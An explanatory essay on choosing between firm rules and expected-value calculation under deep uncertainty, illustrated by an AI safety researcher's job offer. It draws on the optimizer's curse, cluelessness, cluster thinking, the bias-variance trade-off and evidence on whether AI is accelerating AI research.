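# Simple rules versus explicit calculation under deep uncertainty in AI strategy

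## What is the choice between a rule and a calculation, and why is AI strategy deeply uncertain?

People who want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence have to decide, for example, which job to take, which research to fund, or when a company should hold back a new system. They can estimate the consequences of each option and choose the best, or they can adopt a rule beforehand and follow it. Psychologists, economists and moral philosophers have argued for decades over which method works better, usually with medicine, investment or public works in mind. The question is harder to settle for AI because the people who know the technology best disagree about how it will develop, and nobody has a long record of similar cases to consult.

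A frontier AI developer, one of the handful of companies that train the most capable models, offers a university AI safety researcher a job on its safety team. She would have access to unreleased models and some say, perhaps a small one, in how the company handles them. She would also lend her reputation to a company whose products worry her, and some of her work might help it build stronger models sooner. She can try to estimate the net effect of taking the job. Or she can follow a rule she wrote down two years ago, before any company had shown interest in her: do not work for a company that trains frontier models.

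### From bright lines to open-ended optimization

The estimate has a standard form. The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV(option) = P(outcome 1) × V(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × V(outcome 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If the patient's death is valued at −100, a full cure at +100 and partial relief at +90, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows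 that one of the other two would do better.

In theory, the job offer fits the same form. Suppose the researcher sees only two possible outcomes: her work makes the company's models safer, which she scores at +50, or it mostly helps the company move faster, which she scores at −60. Staying at the university is worth a certain +4. If she gives the good outcome a probability of 60%, the job has an expected value of 6 and she should accept. At 55%, its expected value is 0.5 and she should stay. Case-by-case calculation means repeating this process for every decision and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

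A heuristic is a simple decision procedure that deliberately ignores some of the available information, such as "Take the job if the two colleagues you trust most would take it." A firm rule is one that a person follows even when a fresh calculation in the case at hand favours breaking it. How much information a procedure uses does not determine how firmly people follow it, although people tend to use the two terms interchangeably. For example, hospital staff can follow a forty-page protocol firmly, and someone using a crude rule of thumb can abandon it as soon as it looks wrong.

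Rules also vary in firmness. The firmest is a bright line, such as the researcher's rule against working for any frontier developer. A default with exceptions is slightly less firm, such as declining unless the company agrees in writing that she may publish what she finds. She named that exception in advance and can check it in an afternoon. The similar-sounding "decline unless there is a very strong reason" brings back much of the calculation, because she has to weigh the reason. With open-ended optimization, at the opposite extreme, she has no default and every consideration counts, including options that nobody has offered her yet, such as negotiating a different role or joining for one year and then leaving.

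A firm rule can also be based on calculation. The researcher may well have chosen hers by estimating how people in her position fare with and without it, but she gave up the freedom to redo the estimate on the day of the offer.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

She had no particular basis for her figure of 60%, and the economist Frank Knight would have objected to treating it like the odds on a die. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people can measure the probabilities, either by reasoning (as with dice) or from statistics on many similar events. In one of his examples, a champagne producer knows from experience roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases so unlike any others that there are no similar events to count, such as the launch of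 a new kind of business.

A well-known reply is that a researcher can always produce a probability to calculate with, because the odds at which she would bet on the good outcome reveal one. This is true, but it helps only with what she ought to do given her beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes from what she ought to do given her evidence. Two equally careful colleagues could look at the same facts and arrive at probabilities of 40% and 75%. If each ran the calculation, they would reach opposite conclusions, and neither could point to a mistake the other had made.

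Later work on policy analysis includes this kind of disagreement in its definition of deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes deep uncertainty as a state in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to use in it, or how to value the outcomes. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, have applied the idea to water supply, energy and coastal flooding. A shorter definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) covers only the relationships among actions, consequences and probabilities. It leaves out how to value the outcomes, which is too important to omit for AI.

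The job offer involves all three parts. The researcher's model describes how her joining the company would affect what happens. Safety staff may slow a reckless project down, or they may make it respectable enough to continue. If an equally good candidate would otherwise take the post, her choice may change very little. These are different accounts of cause and effect, and adjusting a probability does not turn one into another. She then has to estimate probabilities, such as how likely the company is to keep its promises under commercial pressure, or how soon dangerous systems will arrive. She also has to make a value judgment about how a small change in the chance of human extinction compares with the technology's nearer benefits and with what she owes her present students. Some philosophers object that expected value gives implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, but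 others think those outcomes deserve that weight, and more data about AI would not settle the disagreement.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Disagreement about the model is the hardest of the three to picture, but one current example is the dispute over how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. If they already do much of that work, progress could compound and the time left for safety research could be short. The researcher would then have strong reasons both to go where the newest systems are and to avoid speeding up that progress. If AI is only a useful tool for programmers, she has time to spend some years on slower work at the university.

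Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A month later, however, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this process, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the systems that follow. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, traces the comments to the Financial Times and adds that Kavukcuoglu was explaining the lab's stronger competitive position.

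The two statements clash more in tone than in logic. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a lab might need a great deal of help from AI just to maintain its old rate of progress. AI would then be a major factor without speeding progress up. Still, outsiders who read only the October document would have quite a different picture of what is happening inside the company from those who read only the November interview.

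The third piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, which the company published in November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

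The sharp kink in the curve may well come from AI speeding up AI research, but the curve alone cannot establish that. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research all at once, and had spare computing power to exploit. The timing fits what the company has said publicly about the model it released around then. The measurement also has weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that loss covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. Two broader indices of capability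 show no such break. METR's researchers have suggested that differences in how well models use long outputs might explain the gap between the loss curve and these indices, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research.

A small METR team also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and the main estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes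 other labs' models.

From there on, small changes in the model can change the result a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. She treats capability as the product of computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and she settles on two to three times. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If those two inputs count equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten times, which she says is very uncertain. If she had given labour a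 weight of one third instead of one half, she would have had to cube the speed-up in methods, and four to nine would have become eight to 27.

Others reject the starting point. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous writer has kept since 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-off boost later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for the general idea, finding that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

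METR's team may have had good grounds for crediting AI instead, but outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. The three companies may also differ from one another, in which case some of the apparent disagreement is not real. The researcher with the job offer still has to act on some picture of the whole industry, and in December 2026 the experts do not agree on one.

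### Predicting well and acting well

How well a procedure predicts and how well it guides action are separate questions, but people often answer one with evidence about the other. Much of the research behind ecological rationality (the view that a decision procedure is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which it is used) evaluates procedures by how well they predict. Tallies of AI forecasts also measure predictive accuracy.

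Jill knows exactly what to do, although she has no idea which drug is the cure. Even if she were 90% sure that it was drug B, she would still choose drug A, because drug B's expected value would be 80 and drug A's is 90.

A forecasting score also leaves out things that matter when someone has to act. The researcher would like the salary and the access, so her estimates may drift towards accepting without her noticing. A rule written before the offer is less vulnerable to this bias. The company can keep improving its terms until her calculation favours accepting. It gains nothing by doing this if it knows she will refuse on principle. But her rule may be wrong about this company, in which case she turns down a post where she would have done a lot of good. She will probably never find out, because she can't see what would have happened had she accepted.

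She can still care about consequences. In 1971, the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished between a criterion of right, which determines what a person ought to do, and a decision procedure, which is how the person works that out. Someone can accept expected value as the criterion while doubting that she should compute it for every decision. Lempert (2025) raises a related doubt about public policy in the same RAND paper, writing that under deep uncertainty, methods that depend on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

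The argument over pretraining loss has the same split. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures partly to propose that labs adopt limits on loss, with each lab promising not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set a little beyond GPT-4 would probably not have stopped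 GPT-5.2.

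## Why does expected-value calculation mislead when the probabilities are guesses?

The researcher's first calculation used scores of +50 and −60 to keep the arithmetic easy. But she really cares about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which one person can change only slightly. Suppose she guesses that joining the company would lower that chance by 2 in a million, because she would notice problems that others miss, and raise it by 1 in a million, because some of her work would help the company build stronger models sooner. On balance, she would lower it by 1 in a million. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, she would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which makes the offer look very hard to refuse.

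But she has no data behind either guess. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the benefit is between 0.67 and 6 in a million and the harm between 0.33 and 3. Taking the job could then raise the chance of catastrophe by as much as 2.3 in a million, an expected loss of 19,000 lives, or lower it by as much as 5.7 in a million, saving 45,000 in expectation. She can't tell whether taking it would do good or harm.

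Expected value can still guide a decision when the sign of the effect is unknown. Doctors prescribe drugs that harm some patients, because the average effect is good. Suppose the researcher treats every error up to a factor of three as equally likely, counting a doubling and a halving as errors of the same size, and assumes that the two errors are independent. There is then about a 23% chance that joining does net harm, but on average she still lowers the risk by about 1.2 in a million, so she should accept. But her assumption about the errors is also a guess. A colleague might think that people in her position usually overestimate the good they will do by a factor of two. If he is right, the average effect is zero.

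### The best-looking option tends to disappoint

Even if an analyst's guesses are unbiased, she will tend to overestimate the option she picks, because she picks the one with the highest guess. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and her estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate has an 84% chance of being below 1, but the chance that all ten are is only 0.841^10, or about 18%. So 82% of the time, at least one worthless option looks worth 1 or more. On average, the option she picks looks worth 1.54. With three options the figure is 0.85, so considering more options increases the overestimate, although each extra option adds less than the one before.

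The result does not depend on the options being equal. In a short proof, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, compares the option the analyst picks with the one that is truly best:

estimate(picked) − value(picked) ≥ estimate(picked) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the picked one. The last expression is the error in a single unbiased estimate, which averages zero, so the disappointment on the left must average zero or more.

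The curse weakens only slowly as the options' true values move apart. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time but should still expect the chosen option to fall 0.54 short of its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which they traced to an error in their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse. Estimates of the value of two AI safety jobs both depend on the researcher's guess about how dangerous AI is, and if that guess is too high, both jobs look too good and neither gains an advantage over the other. Shared errors help much less in a comparison between a safety job and one in malaria control.

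Disappointment would not matter much if she had picked the right option anyway. She goes wrong mainly when some estimates are noisier than others, because noisy estimates are more likely to be extreme and so to win. The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what she would have expected of that kind of option before analysing it:

corrected estimate = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

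With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, the fraction of the estimate to keep is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. A speculative project that looks worth 3 is then adjusted to 0.75. A well-studied project with an error variance of one third keeps 75% of its estimate, so if it looks worth 1.5, it is adjusted to about 1.1 and ranks higher. If both estimates were equally noisy, they would shrink in the same proportion and the ranking would not change.

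The researcher first calculated that the job had an expected value of 6, while staying at the university was worth 4 for certain. If jobs of this kind average 0 and her error variance is three times the prior variance, the job's expected value drops to 1.5 and she should stay. But if she believes such jobs vary widely in value, so that the prior variance is three times the error variance, it drops only to 4.5 and she should take the job.

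Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires somebody to supply these distributions. Analysts can sometimes estimate them from the options themselves, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method appears in both Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one from a year later, according to the Statistical Modeling blog's *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). A funder with several hundred similar grants on file could do this, but the researcher has only one offer, and nobody has measured how much any past safety job changed the chance of a catastrophe.

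### Effects nobody can foresee

Shrinkage corrects her estimates of the effects she has thought of. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are clueless about most of what follows from their actions, which is a problem for any morality that judges actions by all their consequences. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes how this happens even with a trivial act such as stopping to help an old woman across the road. The stop delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. Everything that person does, including having children, is a consequence of the stop.

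Greaves rejects some philosophers' hopes that such effects fade or that the good and bad ones cancel out. If each effect is like a random step left or right, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many effects make the typical imbalance between good and bad twice as large.

Greaves answers that the effects cancel in expectation, even if they don't cancel in fact. For every story in which helping the woman leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. The two get the same probability, so they drop out of the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them, and that the principle contradicts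 itself. For example, if you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle gives it a 1 in 2 chance of being red when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a 1 in 10 chance when they are ten named colours, including red. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some narrower version must hold, since medical statistics depend on something very like it.

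Greaves worries mainly about complex cluelessness, in which people have good reasons on both sides, the reasons are of different kinds, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Insecticide-treated bednets save children from malaria. They may also change the size of the population for generations, which could be good or bad and could matter more than the lives saved directly. The arguments that the world has too many people differ in kind from the arguments that it has too few, so they don't simply cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, denies that the simple and complex cases differ and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. Either way, the job offer is a complex case, because the argument that safety staff restrain a company and the argument that they make it respectable concern different mechanisms, and the researcher has some evidence for each.

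She might use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This describes her ignorance more honestly, but she then needs a rule for choosing. If an option is acceptable whenever some probability in her range favours it, she may join, stay, or do almost anything else. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, point out that such a rule would also permit someone to skip work and spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park. Under a stricter rule, an option is acceptable only if every probability in the range favours it, and neither joining nor staying meets that standard.

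A range of probabilities also covers only outcomes that the decision-maker can describe. Whole classes of outcome have not occurred to anyone, or only in the vaguest terms, a problem called unawareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to neolithic people trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first century, who could not even have framed the important questions. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the idea to work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. He assumes that such work could lower the chance that AI permanently displaces humans by up to 2 percentage points. It could also raise that chance by up to 1 point, because it might speed up AI development or make companies complacent. He admits that he made up these figures, because he thinks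 nobody has grounds for narrower ones.

DiGiovanni also argues that people discover considerations in a biased way. Those who want to act may think more readily of reasons for acting, and everyone hears mostly from their own circle. The considerations the researcher knows about are therefore not a fair sample, and she does not know which way the sample is biased. He concludes that anyone who gives equal weight to everyone affected, however distant, has no grounds for preferring any action to another.

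Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill disagree. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable range would include a probability that implies work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire. The organisers of a 2026 *Cluelessness Critiques Competition* announced it partly because DiGiovanni's argument had drawn little public response and no definitive critique. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of the entries, identifies a weakness in the argument, which is that it is unclear at what point someone's understanding becomes too coarse for her to trust her best guess.

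### Doing one's best with tiny probabilities

In reply to such objections, the philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that expected value theory has very good foundations and that people should stick with it. His advice was to "do your best with probabilities and values". Refusing to guess does not produce a better estimate, even when the best guess is poor.

Thorstad and Mogensen answer Broome with the example of choosing between getting up early and sleeping in. Someone who gets up early might, through a long chain of events, help to prevent an existential catastrophe. If she gives this a probability of 10^-16, and sleeping in offers nothing comparable, she should get up. But if sleeping in has a 10^-14 chance of preventing a similar catastrophe, she should stay in bed. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the two options are worth 1 life and 100 lives in expectation, which far outweighs anything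 else about her morning. Yet people have no sense of the difference between one chance in 10 quadrillion and one in 100 trillion, so if she followed Broome's advice, her decision would depend on whichever number happened to come to mind.

Some philosophers propose treating very small probabilities as zero. Thorstad and Mogensen object that nobody knows where the cut-off should be. One in a thousand is too high, since no sensible person ignores every risk of that size. And someone who can't tell whether a probability is 10^-14 or 10^-16 can't tell whether it falls below a cut-off between the two.

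The example is deliberately mundane, and the researcher's case is less extreme. Her figures are around one in a million, and she can at least describe how each effect would come about. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves think that only ordinary decisions call for ignoring long-term effects, and that a person with a billion dollars to give away should model them in detail. But the researcher's verdict is sensitive in the same way, because it depends on whether the benefit is larger than the harm, and she would have found it just as natural to write the two numbers the other way round.

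### One long argument or several short ones

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, described another way to limit the influence of shaky numbers. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, fills in a best guess at each step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person judges the decision from several perspectives and gives the less certain ones little weight, however extreme the conclusions they lead to.

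His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might slightly raise the odds of colonising space. To be cautious, the sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for various weaknesses, which leaves one part in 8,000. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it easily could be if it includes trillions of future lives. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of space research. She weighs it against the vaccine charity's stronger organisation, the support of experts and the better record of similar charities, and chooses the vaccines.

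Karnofsky's main argument is that a single error can ruin an estimate that multiplies many probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson once justified having his body frozen after death by listing ten conditions for it to work and giving each a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of the ten really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, his answer is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. The same is true if he left out a condition that unlikely.

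Shrinking an estimate does not necessarily have the same effect as cluster thinking. Someone who calculates expected value and keeps only 1% of a speculative estimate still counts a claim of 100,000 as 1,000, while a cluster thinker would give that claim no more weight than a claim of 10. To get the same result as the cluster thinker, they have to assume that larger claims come with larger errors, which is often reasonable but is another judgment. The drawback of cluster thinking is that it rules out in advance giving enormous weight to the argument about future lives, even if that argument is right and deserves it. Karnofsky accepts that sequence thinking is better for finding new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism, and he expects the two methods to agree when the calculation is robust.

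Using cluster thinking, the researcher would consider her estimate alongside the advice of colleagues she trusts and the experience of people who took similar jobs. She would still decide how much weight each perspective gets, so cluster thinking is not a firm rule.

### What careful calculation can repair

Many of these criticisms are aimed at someone who just subtracts her guess of the harm from her guess of the benefit. A careful person would first ask which errors the two guesses share. If an equally good candidate would otherwise take the job, or if the company matters less than she thought, the benefit and the harm of her joining shrink by the same factor, so these errors cannot change whether she raises or lowers the risk. If all the uncertainty were of this kind, she would lower the risk by between 0.33 and 3 in a million, and the worrying range of −2.3 to +5.7 would disappear.

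Whether the expected value is positive depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If she has overestimated that ratio by a factor of two, joining no longer looks good, so she should spend her time looking for evidence about it. She can ask former employees what happened when safety staff last objected to a release, and whether the company used their research to make its products stronger. She can also count indirect effects, such as how her departure would affect her students, and shrink her most speculative estimates the most. This is much better than her first attempt. It corrects for much of the optimizer's curse and, if Greaves is right about indifference, resolves all of simple cluelessness.

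Defenders of expected value also point to the long run. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all of them. Many people would choose the certain option in a single case, but over 100 independent cases the risky policy has only about a 2.8% chance of failing to save more people than the safe one. Few people face the same decision 100 times, so Zhao applies the reasoning to the many different choices people make over a lifetime, and argues that all but the extraordinarily risk-averse should maximise expected value in all of them.

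This is a good argument against excessive caution, but it assumes that the 50% is correct. If the official is always too optimistic and the true figure is 35%, the risky policy saves an average of 350 people per case, compared with 400 for the safe one, and over many cases it will almost certainly save fewer people in total. Repetition averages out luck, but not a mistake that affects every estimate in the same way. The researcher's later choices about AI would probably rest on much the same picture of the industry as this one, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no later choices to average over.

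Careful calculation does not supply a prior either. A sensitivity test can show that the answer flips between one reasonable prior and another, but not which prior to use. Whenever the flip happens within a range that no available evidence can narrow, the decision-maker still faces complex cluelessness.

Unawareness is harder to judge. Some of the critics listed in DiGiovanni's (2026) post, also called *Cluelessness*, think it is enough for people's hunches to be slightly better than chance. Others note that unawareness paralyses nobody in everyday life. DiGiovanni answers that everyday hunches work because people understand the mechanisms involved or have succeeded in similar situations before, and that neither is true of consequences across the whole future. He is probably right about the far future, but his argument is weaker for someone who mainly wants to prevent a disaster in the next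 ten years, since she can know a good deal about how one company treats its safety staff.

A firm rule has the same problem if its only justification is that following it leads to better long-run consequences. DiGiovanni notes that other moral reasons are unaffected. For example, people who follow a rule against dishonesty for its own sake don't need to forecast the whole future to justify it.

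## When do simple rules predict better than complex models?

Nobody will ever know whether the researcher lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in a million. But psychologists and economists have compared simple rules with elaborate calculations on questions with known answers, such as which of two cities has more people, or what share of American doctor visits were for flu in a given week. In many of these tests the simple rule predicted better, even though the calculation used more information and wasn't penalized for the extra effort it took.

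Most researchers had expected rules of thumb to save effort but lose some accuracy. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He thought they do this partly because of the tasks they face, and not only because their minds are limited. Chess, for example, has a best sequence of moves, but no person or computer can work it out.

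From the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and other psychologists developed Simon's idea into ecological rationality, the study of which heuristics suit which environments. An environment here is mainly a set of statistical facts, such as how many past cases people can learn from and how much luck affects the outcome.

### Guessing which city is larger

The group's best-known heuristic is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe as a way to guess which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses cues that are either present or absent. Each cue has a validity, which is how often it points the right way:

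validity = correct guesses using the cue ÷ all guesses the cue makes possible

Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities has more people. She has looked at 40 pairs where only one city had a top-league football team, and that city was larger in 34 of them, so having a team is a cue with a validity of 34 ÷ 40 = 85%. Pairs where both or neither had a team don't count, because the cue can't separate them. In the same way, she finds a validity of 100% for being the national capital, 70% for having a university and 65% for having an airport.

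City A has a team but no university or airport, while City B has a university and an airport but no team. She starts with the most valid cue, but neither city is the capital, so she moves on to the next. Only A has a team, so she guesses that A is larger without checking the university or airport cues. If she had used tallying, a heuristic that counts the cues in each city's favour, she would have picked B by two cues to one.

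Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and adds the weights up. The analyst picks the weights that best fit the cities whose populations she already knows, which requires accounting for overlap between cues. If nearly every city with an airport also has a university, knowing about both helps her little more than knowing about one.

In 1999, Gigerenzer and two co-authors tested three methods, including regression and a simple rule called take-the-best, on 20 datasets, ten of them from a regression textbook. One task was to guess which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest. Regression fitted the first part better, but take-the-best predicted the rest more accurately on average, using only 2.4 cues per guess compared with 7.7 for regression. When Gigerenzer's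 group asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, they said take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

Regression may have been too weak a benchmark. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues used the city task to compare take-the-best with a small neural network and three other flexible methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when trained on up to 40% of the cities, but did worse than them when trained on more. Brighton later pointed out that Chater's team had scored the methods partly on the cities used for training, which favours methods that memorise. When he scored them only on new cities, take-the-best predicted best at every sample size, and he found much the same in most of the 20 datasets.

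### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Irreducible error comes from chance that no method could predict. Bias is how far the average prediction, across many different samples of data, would be from the true value. Variance is how much the predictions would differ from one sample to the next.

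Suppose a foundation wants to predict how many months late its next research project will finish. Such projects run 8 months late on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, though nobody at the foundation knows this. The irreducible error is therefore 6² = 36. One grant officer always predicts 6 months. Her guess is 2 months too low, which adds a squared bias of 2² = 4, but it has no variance because it doesn't depend on data. Her colleague predicts the average delay of the past projects on file, which has no bias but has a variance of 36 divided by the number of projects.

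| Prediction | Irreducible error | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 36 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Average of 4 past projects | 36 | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| Average of 9 past projects | 36 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Average of 36 past projects | 36 | 0 | 1 | 37 |

With four projects on file, the officer who ignores the data and makes a fixed guess predicts delays better than her colleague, who uses the average of past delays. They do equally well with nine projects, and with more than nine he predicts better. More flexible methods need more data to match the fixed guess. If he fits a regression with ten weights, for team size, budget and so on, its variance is roughly ten times that of the plain average. If those details turn out not to affect the delay, he would need about 90 projects to do as well as she does.

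The fixed guess does well only because it is fairly close to the truth. If these projects ran 14 months late, its total error would be 36 + 64 = 100, while her colleague's error, using just two past projects, would be 36 + 18 = 54.

The same reversal happens with real data. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, in which the task is to guess which of two houses sold for more, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, and worse when both learned from 100.

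Gigerenzer and Brighton show that a model that can't match the truth can still predict better than one that can. They made up a climate whose yearly temperatures followed a cubic curve, then fitted other curves to 30 noisy readings. A quadratic can't match a cubic however much data it gets, but it predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which could have matched the cubic exactly but used its extra flexibility to fit the noise.

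Take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues, which can reduce its variance but does not always do so. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that reorders the remaining cues after each step to allow for overlap. Plain take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where the cues largely repeated one another, but worse in another where the cues were unrelated. It had no bias in either environment, so its worse predictions in the second came from higher variance.

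### Dividing money equally

An investor choosing among N assets can put 1/N of her money into each. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how she should divide her money if she knows each asset's expected return, how much its return varies and how the assets' returns move together. He later won a Nobel prize for this work, but according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he split his own retirement savings equally.

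DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's and several that economists had designed to cope with estimation errors. According to a 2006 draft, *1/N*, they estimated each model from the previous ten years of returns, recorded its portfolio's return in the following month, then moved the window forward a month and repeated this until the data ran out. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

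None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division. In one dataset, made up of sectors of the American stock market, equal division had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19. Markowitz's method would have had a ratio of 0.38 with perfect hindsight, but its ratio was 0.08 when it used only past data.

DeMiguel and colleagues explain this with two assets that each have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The best portfolio holds half of each. But an investor who estimates the first asset's return at 9% and follows Markowitz's formula will put 635% of her money into it and sell short the other asset to the value of 535% of her money. Because the two assets move almost together, the mistaken extra percentage point looks like nearly riskless profit. This is the optimizer's curse again, and here the size of the bet grows with the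 error.

They also worked out how much data the optimizer would need. The simplest case is one in which the investor knows the risks exactly and has to estimate only the expected returns. Markowitz's method then does better on average once

months of data > N ÷ (S² − E²)

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and E is that of equal division. For American stocks they used S = 0.15 and E = 0.12. With 25 assets, the investor needs 25 ÷ (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,100 months, and with 50 assets about 6,200. Having to estimate the risks as well makes little difference here, and the published figures are around 3,000 and 6,000 months.

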